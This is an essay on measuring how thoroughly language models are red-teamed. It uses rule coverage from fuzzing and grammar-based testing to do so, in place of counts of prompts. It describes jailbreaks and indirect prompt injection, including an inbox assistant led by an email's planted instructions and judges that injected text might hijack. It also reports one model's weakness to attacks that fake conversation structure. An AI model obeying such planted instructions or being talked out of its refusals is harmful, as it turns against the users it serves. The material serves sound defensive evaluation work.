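# Measuring how thoroughly a language model has been red-teamed: coverage of generator rules instead of counts of prompts

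## Fuzzing, red teaming and the problem of counting prompts

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, usually before release, to find inputs that make it misbehave. People write some of the attacks by hand, and programs do much of the rest, generating thousands of adversarial prompts and sending them to the model under test, called the target. The number of prompts is the easiest measure of thoroughness to report, but it is a poor one, because ten thousand prompts can be the same attack with different nouns.

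Software testers faced the same problem long before language models existed. They also used programs to generate test inputs, and over several decades they developed ways to describe a set of tests by the kinds of input it contains. It is an open question whether those measures work for adversarial prompts, and discussing it properly requires some terms from both fields.

### Testing software with generated inputs

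Fuzzing is the practice of feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input and watching for it to break. It began when Miller, Fredriksen or So was logged in to a workstation over a telephone line during a storm, and the rain put stray characters on the line that crashed ordinary system programs. The three then wrote a small program called fuzz that emits random characters, which they describe in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They ran it against 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX and could crash 25 to 33% of the programs on any version they tested. They deliberately used a coarse criterion for failure, counting only crashes and hangs, so a program that exited normally with a wrong answer passed.

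Property-based testing checks whether a program meets a stated requirement, rather than whether it crashes. The requirement is written as a property, a claim that should hold for every input. *Do Judge a Test by its Cover* (Goldstein, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form as $\forall x.\, P(x, f(x))$, where $f$ is the program under test and $P$ is a check that a computer can run. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that optimises expressions, where every expression should evaluate to the same result with and without the optimisations. A generator produces random expressions and the testing tool checks each one. If the two results differ, the expression is a counterexample. The tool then "shrinks" it by looking for smaller variants that still fail until it finds no more, so that the programmer has a short example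 to read.

A generator is any program, grammar or prompted language model that produces test inputs by making a series of choices. Each named choice available to it is a rule. A grammar for arithmetic, for example, might have one rule that produces a sum and another that produces a single digit.

In coverage-guided fuzzing, the tool also records which branches of the program's code each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reached a new branch and mutates them to try to reach code deeper in the program. Language models have no obvious equivalent of this internal feedback.

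Without such guidance, a generator wastes much of its effort. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a random generator may produce the same or nearly the same test many times before it finds a bug, because it draws each input independently. Counts of prompts have the same problem, since many of the prompts may be near-duplicates. Their tool discards most generated inputs and runs only those that add new combinations of features. In their experiments, it found bugs with about a tenth as many tests on average.

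### When testing is enough

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Testers still have to decide when they have tested enough. In their 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May trace the modern treatment of this problem to John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who asked in the mid-1970s what a set of tests must exercise for a clean result to imply a correct program. Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion for which all satisfying test sets give the same pass or fail result, and for which at least one such set can reveal each error in the program. Other researchers soon showed that no computable criterion meets both demands, and the field turned to practical approximations.

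These approximations are called test adequacy criteria. A criterion can be a stopping rule, which takes the program, its specification and the tests so far and returns yes or no, or a measurement, which returns a number between 0 and 1. Setting a threshold turns a measurement into a stopping rule. With statement coverage, for example, a tester can report that the tests have executed 80% of the program's statements, or can stop testing once they have executed all of them.

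An adequacy score does not depend on whether the program's outputs are right, so testers must check those as well, as Zhu and colleagues stress. The score describes the tests and only indirectly the program. Zhu and colleagues concede in their survey that the exact relationship between any given criterion and the reliability of software that satisfies it "remains unclear". In practice, much of the value of measuring adequacy is in finding the requirements that the tests have not met. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* treats an unmet requirement chiefly as a hint about which test to write next.

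### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines AI red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, including unforeseen behaviour. Practitioners describe a looser activity. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models and concluded that the activity is manual, limit-seeking and never malicious. The chipmaker NVIDIA, whose staff took part in that study, says in *Defining LLM Red Teaming* that the aim is to explore rather than to measure security, and that one failure is enough to show that the failure is possible.

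A single confirmed failure shows a problem regardless of how thorough the campaign was. But if a red team finds nothing, or finds three failures, the developer needs to know what was tried. NVIDIA, for example, uses red-team findings to decide whether to release a model. Automation makes this need greater. In the automated version that NIST describes, an attacker model writes prompts, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this work back to fuzzing and coverage-guided testing.

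Two kinds of attack recur in this literature. In a jailbreak, the model's own user tries to get round the restrictions on its output, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. Prompt injection exploits the fact that a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream, with no reliable way to tell them apart. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, without ever interacting with the model directly. For example, an assistant that summarises someone's inbox may carry out instructions planted in an email.

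The two have different standard test sets. HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), compares 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences on a set of 510 harmful behaviours. AgentDojo, from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), simulates workplaces, banks and travel agencies in which a tool-using model does a user's task while an attacker tries to divert it. It started with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, and the number of security cases had passed 900 by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

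### The attack success rate and the judge

The usual headline result is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe its components in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A tester starts from a base prompt $P$, a plain harmful request. A jailbreak transforms $P$ into a new prompt $P'$. The target answers $P'$ with a response $R$, and the judge assigns $J(R; P) = 1$ if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. The ASR is the share of attacks that score 1. The judge compares $R$ with the original request $P$, however the jailbreak reworded it.

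Studies calculate the attack success rate (ASR) over different units. For HarmBench it is the share of test cases that elicit a given behaviour, and for AgentDojo the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Other studies allow several attempts at each scenario and count the scenario as a success for the attacker if any attempt works. If exactly one of the ten attempts at each scenario succeeds, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. Such differences have led to a dispute over whether published rates can be compared at all.

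Judges also make mistakes. A judge may be a person, a simple program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the ideal standard it stands in for, which testers generally cannot consult. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on awkward cases, such as responses that open with a refusal and then comply, or that contain harmful material on a different subject from the one requested. Many of the judges used in earlier work were not robust to these cases. Prompt injection adds another risk, because text that hijacks the target might also hijack a model acting as judge. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore check success with ordinary code that inspects the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether money was transferred.

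### Ten thousand prompts against two hundred

In an invented example, one team writes a single template, a fictional framing with a blank for the request, and fills the blank in 10,000 ways. The target's developers have already trained it against this framing, and it refuses every time. A second team writes ten prompts for each of 20 techniques and sends all 200. The target fails on three of the ten prompts for each of three techniques, which makes nine failures and an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.5%.

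The first campaign used fifty times as many prompts as the second but tried only one technique out of twenty. Its clean record is very good evidence about that technique and almost none about the other nineteen. If the template had worked, the first team might have reported 9,000 failures and an ASR of 90%, but the developers would still have had only one weakness to fix. The number of attempts per technique does matter, and the second campaign's ten are few, because a technique that works one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of producing no successes in ten independent attempts ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

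Real campaigns show the same pattern. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites results from ASPIRE, an automated red-teaming system. A version that only exploited its existing attacks had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found far fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

Damianakis and Psounis also generalize the argument. Let $R_c$ be how well a target survives the best available attacker restricted to one class of technique, $c$. An attacker needs only one class that works, so the target's robustness is the smallest $R_c$ over all classes. If a campaign tries only some classes, the smallest value it finds is at least as large as the true minimum, so narrow testing can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it. Their example is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios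 at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique that fakes the structure of a conversation. This is one model and one technique, but the general attacker missed much of that weakness despite a generous budget.

Benchmarks can be narrow in the same way. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) maps HarmBench, AgentDojo and a third test set, InjecAgent, onto a grid of attack targets and techniques. The three have no cell in common. Together they contain more than 2,000 behaviours and test cases but cover only 6 of the grid's 24 cells. The grid is the paper's own, and a different one would give a different fraction. Private test suites may well fill some of the gaps. Still, no one would have guessed from the number of behaviours and test cases that they cover only a quarter of the grid.

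### Describing a campaign by its rules

The alternative is to treat each attack technique as a rule of a generator and to record which rules a campaign has exercised. A campaign is all the test inputs run against one target under one plan and budget. Rule coverage is the share of feasible rules, or of feasible combinations of rules, that the campaign has exercised. In the invented example, rule coverage is 5% for the first team and 100% for the second.

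Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered only once an attack of that kind has worked, so a very robust target would score low on their measure however hard the testers tried. It therefore helps to distinguish tested rules from broken ones. A rule is tested once it has received at least a stated number of valid trials, whatever their outcome, and broken once the testers have confirmed at least one failure under it. If the stated number is ten, the second team above has twenty tested rules and three broken ones.

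A list of that kind can summarise a software-testing campaign fairly well, because a programming language or file format usually has a finite grammar that defines every valid input. Attacks on a language model have no such grammar. NVIDIA calls the range of possible attacks infinite, since people keep devising new methods and text can be rearranged without end. Any list of techniques therefore depends on who compiled it. The interview study by Inie and colleagues yielded 35 techniques grouped under twelve strategies, while the taxonomy behind *AutoPI* has 34 techniques for prompt injection alone, divided into 132 finer ones. The same campaign would get a different score on each list, and 100% on either would mean only that the campaign had covered every technique listed.

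The other difficulty is that a generated prompt may lose its meaning. Software testing has a similar problem. Some tools generate C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which the language assigns no result. Keles and colleagues recount how shrinking such a program by the grammar alone is likely to reintroduce undefined behaviour, which makes the counterexample worthless, so testers use a separate detector to catch it. In red teaming, an attacker model might recast a harmful request as a story and lose the request along the way. The target then replies with a harmless story and the judge correctly records no failure, but counting this as a trial would overstate how much the rule has been tested. A trial is valid only if the prompt applies the intended rule and still carries the intended request. No detector can check this mechanically for free-form text, so a person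 or another model has to read the prompt and decide, and either can be mistaken.

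## How generator-based testing measures coverage

When the generator is a grammar, its rules are already written down, and a program can work out which of them a given input used. Testers can then measure coverage by counting, but they have to decide what to count, because a set of tests can use every rule and still miss most of the ways rules combine.

### Using every rule once

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, called productions, for replacing symbols. The generator begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing symbols until only literal text is left. In a grammar for arithmetic, an addition might become a smaller addition, a plus sign and a multiplication. In 1972 Paul Purdom published an algorithm for testing parsers, the programs that recover the structure of a text. It quickly produces a small set of short sentences that together use every production at least once. The corresponding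 coverage measure is the share of productions that appear in at least one test, and it is the weakest measure in use.

Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*, describe Purdom's approach as a preference. Whenever the generator has a choice, it takes an alternative it has not used before. This works well if the alternatives sit side by side, like ten digits in one rule. Their counterexample arranges the digits in a chain instead. The symbol S0 becomes either "0" or S1, S1 becomes either "1" or S2, and so on down to S9, which becomes "9". A generator that chooses evenly at random writes a 0 half the time and a 1 a quarter of the time. It writes a 9 only about once in 500 attempts, since it has to make the same even choice nine times in a row. (That comes to 1/512. The paper prints 1/1024.)

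Purdom's preference helps only at the start. Once the generator has used both alternatives of S0, it no longer favours either, so it writes 0 half the time even though most of the digits further down the chain are still unused. If it tries the alternatives in their written order, it needs 512 digits on average to produce all ten. Havrikov and colleagues found the same structure in a real JavaScript grammar, where an identifier is either one character or a character followed by another identifier. Two identifiers are enough to cover both alternatives, and after that nothing steers the generator towards the characters it has not used.

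A generator with more lookahead could solve that problem without changing the measure. But the measure also doesn't account for context. Suppose a compiler has a routine that turns $a \times (b + c)$ into $a \times b + a \times c$. A test set can use every production for addition and multiplication without ever placing an addition inside a multiplication, in which case the routine never runs.

### Chains of nested symbols

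To take context into account, Havrikov and colleagues draw the grammar as a graph, with arrows from each symbol to the symbols that can appear directly inside it. They number each occurrence of a symbol separately, so that the plus sign in `x+y` is different from the one in `+x`. A k-path is a chain of $k$ symbols in which each symbol appears directly inside the one before it. Every input also has a derivation tree, which records the productions that built it, and any k-path in the tree is also a k-path in the graph. For a set of inputs $S$, where input $i$ has derivation tree $d_i$ and $G$ is the grammar's graph, k-path coverage is

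$$\mathrm{pathcov}_k(S) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i \in S} \mathrm{paths}_k(d_i)\right|}{\left|\mathrm{paths}_k(G)\right|}$$

The numerator counts the distinct k-paths that appear in at least one input, and the denominator counts all those the grammar allows.

Their worked example is the input `x+42` with $k = 2$. The whole expression is an addition made up of a smaller addition, a plus sign and a multiplication, which gives three 2-paths. (In this grammar, a lone term counts as a trivial multiplication, and a lone multiplication as a trivial addition.) The left side adds four more 2-paths, down to the letter "x", and the right side adds five more, down to the digits "4" and "2". The total is 12 of the 125 that the grammar allows, so this input has a 2-path coverage of 9.6%.

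Adding `x+43` to the set covers one new path, the one from the digit symbol to "3". All hundred inputs from `x+00` to `x+99` together cover only 20 of the 125 paths, or 16%. Near-duplicates barely raise coverage, which is the measure's main attraction for anyone worried about inflated test counts.

The number of paths, however, rises steeply with $k$. The same small grammar has 39 1-paths, 125 2-paths, 523 3-paths, 2,331 4-paths and 10,245 5-paths. Computational linguists met a similar limit when they tried to count combinations of alternatives in their own grammars. *Improving Testsuites via Instrumentation* (2000) defines interaction coverage and concludes that requiring full coverage is infeasible in practice.

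Since a program can list all the k-paths in a grammar, it can also build inputs to cover them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. List every k-path in the grammar.
2. Take the next path from the list as the target and start a new derivation tree from the start symbol.
3. At each choice, take the alternative that leads to the next missing symbol of the target in the fewest steps.
4. When the whole target is in the tree, fill in the unfinished parts, usually at random but within a depth limit, so that the result is a complete input.
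5. Remove from the list every k-path that the finished tree contains, including those it contains by accident. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

For example, the target might be the 2-path from an addition to its plus sign. The tree already starts with an addition, so only the plus sign is missing. One alternative leads to it in two steps and the other in nine, so the algorithm takes the first. It then fills in the two sides and might produce `x+y`. That input also contains the paths from the addition to its left and right parts, so the algorithm removes those from the list too. Without step 5, the algorithm would need a separate input for every path.

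### What longer chains gain

Havrikov and colleagues compared their tool, tribble, with Grammarinator, which chooses among a grammar's alternatives at random. They tested 24 open-source Java programs that read JSON, CSV, web addresses or Markdown. For each value of $k$, tribble generated as many files as it needed, and Grammarinator then generated the same number. They repeated this 50 times and measured branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that ran when it read the files.

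| $k$ | Files generated for JSON (average) | Files generated for Markdown (average) | Programs on which tribble covered more branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 653 | 12 of 24 |
| 2 | 35 | 980 | 22 of 24 |
| 3 | 58 | 1,880 | 23 of 24 |
| 5 | 201 | 11,409 | 19 of 24 |

At $k = 1$, where tribble only has to include every symbol somewhere, it does no better than random generation. It does worse on the JSON programs, because it isn't required to nest lists and objects inside one another, and nesting triggers much of the code. On json-flattener, one of these programs, tribble covered 50% of branches and Grammarinator 62%. At $k = 2$, tribble covered 68%, against Grammarinator's 62%. The largest gaps were among the programs that read web addresses. On one of them, autolink, tribble reached 63% at $k = 5$ and Grammarinator 29%.

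Grammarinator began to catch up with tribble at $k = 5$, partly because tribble had so many paths to cover that Grammarinator was allowed to generate many more files. Havrikov and colleagues also suggest that context stops mattering at some depth. A typical JSON parser runs the same code for a list nested three levels deep as for one nested two levels deep, so longer paths distinguish between inputs that the program treats the same way. The right $k$ therefore depends on the program, and a tester cannot determine it from the grammar alone.

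In a second experiment, they tested whether k-path coverage and branch coverage rise together. They generated many sets of inputs that aimed at only some of the k-paths, including 6,421 sets for JSON and 113,266 for Markdown, and ran every program on the sets in its format. The rank correlation between the two kinds of coverage ranged from 0.46 to 0.98 across the 24 programs, and most values were above 0.75. The correlation was about as strong for $k = 1$ as for $k = 5$, so longer chains did not make the score a better predictor. Part of the correlation may come from the size of the sets, because a set that aims at more paths usually contains more inputs and the experiment did not hold size fixed.

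Their results on defects are less clear-cut. They counted exceptions, the errors a program raises when something goes wrong, but left out those that the program's developers had defined, which they assumed were deliberate messages to the user. At $k = 5$ the two tools triggered 23 exceptions in total. Both tools found 12 of these, tribble alone found 8, and Grammarinator alone found 3. Four of the 23 were probably not defects, because they came from a bug in Grammarinator or from a grammar that was too permissive. Without those four, tribble alone found six and Grammarinator alone found one.

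However, four of those six turned up in only one or two of the 50 runs, and one defect in a Markdown program appeared in 98% of Grammarinator's runs but only 6% of tribble's. Systematic coverage of the grammar found somewhat more defects overall, but it did not make every defect easier to find. Comparing one pair of tools is not enough to show whether higher coverage generally goes with more faults found.

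### Combinations of independent factors

A k-path runs down a tree, so it never includes two nodes that sit side by side. For inputs that consist of separate settings, such as a choice of browser, database and language, testers use t-way coverage instead. If an input has $n$ settings with $v$ possible values each, a t-way combination fixes the values of $t$ of them. There are $\binom{n}{t} v^t$ such combinations. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test, excluding any the system does not allow.

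Goldstein and colleagues illustrate this with four yes/no factors. There are six pairs of factors and four ways to set each pair, which makes 24 two-way combinations. Five tests cover them all:

| Test | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

For w and x, test 1 has no/no, test 2 has no/yes, test 3 has yes/no and test 4 has yes/yes. The five tests also cover all four combinations for each of the other five pairs. Five tests are enough because each one covers six combinations at once. Trying every full setting would take 16 tests.

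A test set with 100% t-way coverage is called a covering array. *Don't Go Down the Rabbit Hole* (Mittelman, Resnick and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a compiler with five optimisations that can each be on or off. Six of the 32 possible configurations are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two optimisations. For $n$ factors with $v$ values each, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, whereas the number of possible configurations is $v^n$, so the saving grows with the number of factors. Adding a factor therefore requires few extra tests, but raising $t$ requires many more.

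This arithmetic makes t-way designs an obvious candidate for testing prompts that combine several attack techniques, but they help only if most failures come from interactions among a few factors. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of a NASA distributed database in which interactions between two parameters caused 93 of 100 known failures, and none of the remaining seven involved more than six parameters.

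### From settings to trees

Programs and many other inputs are trees, with no fixed list of factors. Goldstein and colleagues extend t-way coverage to them by replacing combinations of values with patterns. A pattern specifies $t$ building blocks, called constructors, and their relative positions, with anything allowed in between. One two-way pattern for arithmetic is "a multiplication with an addition somewhere in its right-hand side". The addition may be any number of levels down, whereas each symbol in a k-path must be directly inside the one before. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of valid t-way patterns that at least one test matches. For plain lists of settings, this equals ordinary t-way coverage.

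Lists of true/false values make a small example. Haskell builds a list from cells, each holding one value and the rest of the list, so the constructors are the cell, the empty list, true and false. There are six two-way patterns:

- a cell whose value is true
- a cell whose value is false
- a cell followed at some point by the empty list
- a cell followed by another cell
- a cell with true somewhere after it
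- a cell with false somewhere after it

The list [true, false] matches all of them except the fifth. With another true at the end, it matches the fifth too, so the single list [true, false, true] has 100% two-way coverage.

Goldstein and colleagues first planned to generate covering arrays for such patterns and run only those tests. This failed partly because the arrays required a great deal of computation as $t$ grew. The highest coverage they could generate in reasonable time was 100% four-way coverage, and even then the tests did not reliably catch all the bugs in one of their trial systems.

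They then kept the random generator and "thinned" its output. At each step their tool, QuickCover, generates a fixed number of candidate inputs, scores them, and runs only the highest-scoring one. They call this number the fan-out. Each pattern a candidate matches adds $1/(n+1)$ to its score, where $n$ is the number of times earlier tests have covered that pattern. For example, a candidate that matches one new pattern and one already covered three times scores $1 + 1/4 = 1.25$.

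The first version gave credit only for new patterns and performed substantially worse. Finding some bugs takes more than one test of the same pattern, and once the tests had covered most patterns, the tool could barely distinguish between candidates and reverted to random testing. With the fractional scores, the tool then favours patterns with one previous test, then those with two, and so on. This is direct evidence for counting the trials each rule has received, rather than only recording whether it has received any.

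They tested QuickCover on two systems. The first was a System F interpreter with 19 planted bugs. System F is a small typed language that researchers use as a standard model. The tenfold average reduction in tests came from this interpreter. At a fan-out of 30, the reduction was fifteenfold in their best experiment. Raising $t$ from 2 to 3 or 4 made little or no difference, but a larger fan-out generally helped. If the tool always picked the best candidate, a fan-out of 30 would cut the number of tests thirtyfold, and it achieved about a third of that.

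The second system was an old version of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, with real bugs in one of its optimisation steps. With a fan-out of 2 and $t = 2$, the mean number of tests before a failure fell by 30%, from 21,268 to 14,895, over 100 runs of each method. The paper describes this change as a 42% improvement. Mean time to failure fell by only 23%, from 193 to 149 seconds, because the tool also generates and scores candidates that it never runs. Thinning therefore helps most when running a test takes much longer than generating one, or when testers will run the same tests many times.

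Mittelman and colleagues turn settings into trees differently. They treat each level of nesting as a factor and the constructor at that level as its value. A language with four kinds of term has $4^4 = 256$ patterns over four levels, and 20 of them are enough to cover every combination of constructors at any two levels. Each pattern describes a family of inputs, which a second tool searches systematically. On System F, this method found some of the harder bugs more than 20 times faster than the second tool alone.

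### Reporting what a generator produced

Most property-based testing tools report how often different kinds of input occurred but do not calculate a coverage score, so the tester has to notice what is missing. Many are modeled on QuickCheck, a Haskell library. The tester writes a line of code that labels each input, for example with the length of a list, and QuickCheck prints the percentage of inputs with each label at the end. The output might show that 7% of lists had length 7 and 6% had length 3.

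According to its documentation on Hackage, the Haskell package archive, QuickCheck records how many tests it ran, how many it discarded and how many had each combination of labels. If every rule has its own label, the label counts show how many tests used each combination of rules. Combinations that never occurred are not listed, so the tester has to compare the counts with a separate list of expected combinations.

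QuickCheck can also enforce minimum coverage. A tester uses `coverTable` to name the expected labels in advance and set a minimum percentage for each. With `checkCoverage`, QuickCheck then keeps testing until it can determine, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, whether the generator meets those minimums. If the generator falls short, the test fails, even if the program under test behaved correctly.

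Not all testing frameworks have these features. *Tyche* (Goldstein, Tao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the most popular framework in each of six programming languages. Four frameworks reported how many inputs they had run and how many they had discarded, and four could add up labels. Only one warned the tester about a poor distribution of inputs.

Their tool, Tyche, turns such records into charts. The first chart groups inputs by both validity and uniqueness, because early users had found it hard to tell from separate figures how many inputs were both invalid and duplicate. Other charts show the distribution of any feature the tester has labelled. In one example, the inputs are red-black trees, a data structure that keeps its entries sorted, and the chart of tree sizes shows that most of the trees are empty. A test of insertion that nearly always starts from an empty tree will pass easily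 but give little evidence that insertion works.

Tyche reads a log with one line per input. Each line gives the input, its labels and whether it passed, failed or was discarded as invalid. A red-teaming log could mark invalid trials in the same way.

To see whether the charts help, Goldstein, Tao and colleagues asked 40 people to rank sets of three generators by how well they would find bugs. Each person did four tasks, two with Tyche and two with the text output of a standard Python framework. The researchers had established the correct rankings by planting bugs and measuring how quickly each generator exposed them. People made significantly fewer mistakes with Tyche on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, almost everyone ranked the generators correctly with either tool, because the standard output included a warning that fewer than 10% of one generator's inputs were valid.

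Participants' confidence was not a good guide to their performance. Most were students, and the researchers had chosen the labels for them. The study therefore supports showing testers the distribution of inputs, but it does not establish that testers would think of the revealing labels themselves.

### When the system under test replies

In all the methods so far, each test is a single input. Many systems instead exchange a series of messages with the tester, and what the tester can validly send next depends on the last reply. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2026) extends k-paths to this case. It mainly tests network protocols, the fixed exchanges computers use to send email, transfer files or look up addresses. Protocol testing is the closest that software testing comes to a multi-turn conversation with a language model.

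A single grammar describes the whole conversation and tags each message with the party that sends it. In the email protocol, for example, the client greets the server, and the server returns the greeting or reports an error. The grammar has an alternative for each reply, and each alternative leads to the messages that may follow it. A k-path can therefore run through several stages of a conversation. Even at $k = 1$, full coverage means that every command has both succeeded and failed wherever the grammar allows both.

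A tester can measure this coverage in the usual way but cannot achieve it just by generating messages, because the path also depends on the server's replies. Liggesmeyer and colleagues handle this with a planner. It picks an uncovered path, giving priority to long paths and rarely tried ones, and searches for a sequence of messages that should lead there. If a reply departs from the plan, the planner replans from the current position. If the target has become unreachable, it ends the session and starts again.

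They compared this with choosing valid messages at random, using $k = 5$ and ten runs per system. Both methods soon covered everything the tester's side could send, but they differed when coverage included the replies. For a file-transfer (FTP) server, the planner covered every path in about eight minutes, while random choice took three hours. The last paths to appear depended on a particular sequence of earlier commands, which random choice rarely produced.

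Coverage for the server for internet addresses never got beyond about 82%, however long the test ran, because the grammar included types of reply that this server does not give. A tester who saw only the total might conclude that the campaign was incomplete, even though it had sent every kind of message available. The same ambiguity would affect a coverage score for conversations with a language model. If a path requires the model to comply at the second turn and it always refuses, the gap in coverage reflects the model's robustness, not careless testing. It is safer to report coverage of messages sent and coverage of replies received separately.

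Liggesmeyer and colleagues also compared their method with AFLNet, a coverage-guided fuzzer that mutates recorded conversations. On one file-transfer server, the grammar-based method executed 80.3% of the program's statements in about 13.5 minutes, while AFLNet executed a median of 69.6% in 24 hours. AFLNet reached more of the error-handling code, because the grammar produces only valid messages, which rarely cause errors. The grammar-based method also found a new bug in which the server acknowledged a command to stop encrypting data but kept encrypting it. The server didn't crash, so only a tool with a description of the correct behaviour could have detected the bug. The comparison covers only one other tool and one server, and the figures could be quite different for others.

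One of the case studies tests a language model, GPT-4.1. The grammar generates prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona and write a report on a randomly assembled subject without using a certain string. Code then checks that the reply mentions the subject and does not contain the string. Both the planner and random choice covered this grammar quickly, as expected, because it has only 11 rules and each exchange is one request and one response. A multi-turn attack would be much harder to describe. The attacker's next message depends on whether the model refuses, partly answers or fully complies, so the grammar would need a separate symbol for each kind of reply. A parser can recognise an email server's success by its fixed code, but a language model can word a refusal in any way. A judge would therefore have to classify each reply before anyone could calculate coverage, and the judge's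 mistakes would make the score less accurate.

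## What program feedback adds, and whether a language model has an equivalent

A tester can calculate k-path or t-way coverage from the inputs alone, without running the program. Coverage-guided fuzzing also uses a record of which parts of the program's code each input reached. Red teamers could use this method only if something inside a language model corresponds to those parts.

### The coverage-guided loop

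Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest*, set out the standard loop. The fuzzer starts with a pool of seed inputs, an empty list of failures and an empty record of covered branches. It then works as follows:

1. Pick an input from the pool and make several mutated copies of it.
2. Run the program on each copy and record which branches execute.
3. If the program fails, add the copy to the list of failures.
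4. If the program does not fail but executes a branch that no earlier input reached, add the copy to the pool and the branch to the record.
5. Discard any other copy, and repeat until the time runs out.

Step 4 lets the fuzzer build on partial progress. Suppose a program crashes only on a file with a valid header, a table after the header and a negative number in the table. A random change has a one in a thousand chance of producing each. Random testing has to produce all three at once, which takes about a billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file with a valid header, because that file runs new code, and makes further changes to it. It needs roughly a thousand attempts for each stage.

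The loop works less well on inputs with a strict format. AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, treats every input as a string of bytes. When it mutates an XML document, the result usually has mismatched tags, so it spends most of its time testing how the parser handles errors.

### Zest: mutating a generator's choices

A generator that writes only well-formed documents avoids this problem, but many programs also check whether the parsed input makes sense, and random documents rarely pass that check. Apache Maven, for example, builds Java software from an XML project file. When Padhye and colleagues fed it documents from a simple XML generator, only 0.09% were valid project files.

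Their tool, Zest, applies the coverage-guided loop to the generator's choices. An XML generator makes choices such as the length of a name, each of its letters and the number of child elements, and each choice uses bits from a random source. Zest replaces that source with a stored string of bits, called parameters, so that the same string always produces the same document. It then mutates the string instead of editing the document directly.

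In one example, the string produces an element named "foo" with two children. Changing the byte that sets the first letter turns the name into "Woo" in both the opening and the closing tag, because the generator chooses the name once and uses it for both. Changing the byte that sets the number of children removes the second child and leaves the first unchanged. If the generator needs more bytes than the string contains, Zest supplies them from a fixed pseudo-random sequence, and it ignores any unused bytes. Every string therefore produces a well-formed document.

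Zest also keeps a separate record of the branches that valid inputs have covered. It saves a string if the document reaches a new branch, or if the document is valid and reaches a branch that only invalid ones had reached before. With a single record, if an invalid document reached a branch before being rejected, the fuzzer would discard the first valid document to reach it. The separate record serves the same purpose as counting only valid trials in a red-teaming campaign.

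Padhye and colleagues tested Zest on five Java programs: the build tools Maven and Ant, the JavaScript optimiser Closure, the JavaScript compiler Rhino, and BCEL, a library that checks Java bytecode. They compared it with AFL and with a Java version of QuickCheck, which used the same generators as Zest but no feedback. They ran each tool 20 times on each program, for three hours per run. In the code that runs after parsing, Zest covered between 1.03 and 2.81 times as many branches as the better of the other two tools, with the largest gain on Maven.

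The three tools together exposed ten bugs in that part of the code. Zest found all ten, QuickCheck eight and AFL five. QuickCheck was also less reliable than Zest, which found one bug in Ant in all 20 of its runs, while QuickCheck found it in only two. Zest took at most ten minutes on average to find each bug, but this average excludes runs that missed the bug, and Zest found one of the bugs in only one of its 20 runs.

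AFL did better on the parsers themselves. It covered 1.1 to 1.6 times as much of their code as Zest did and found ten further bugs there, all triggered by malformed input. The generators never produce such input, and feedback can steer a generator only among the inputs it can produce.

In all, the tools produced more than 95,000 failing inputs, which the researchers sorted by hand into about 20 distinct bugs.

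### Why the method depends on branching code

Rule coverage does not depend on the program's code, but it works for ordinary software because different code tends to handle different symbols in the input. A compiler's routine for loops runs only if the input contains a loop, so a test set with no loops cannot expose a bug in that routine. Havrikov and colleagues found a correlation between k-path coverage and branch coverage, which is evidence of this link.

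The link is stronger in some programs than in others. Zest tested Closure and Rhino with the same generator of JavaScript programs, but its advantage over QuickCheck was smaller on Rhino. Padhye and colleagues suggest that this is because Closure performs many optimisations that depend on the input, whereas Rhino compiles each program more directly. Coverage feedback adds little if most inputs follow the same path.

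A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, is close to the limiting case. It turns a prompt into vectors of numbers and passes them through a stack of blocks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, write the calculation in block $i$ as

$$h'_i = L_{\text{attn}}(h_i) + h_i, \qquad h_{i+1} = L_{\text{mlp}}(h'_i) + h'_i$$

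Here $h_i$ is the block's input, also called a hidden state. The attention layer $L_{\text{attn}}$ combines information from different positions in the text, and the MLP layer $L_{\text{mlp}}$ transforms the result. Every prompt, whether a recipe request or a jailbreak, goes through every block in the same order, so branch coverage would be near its maximum after one prompt.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because they send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. But this routing is learned during training, and there is no specification of which requests each sub-network should handle.

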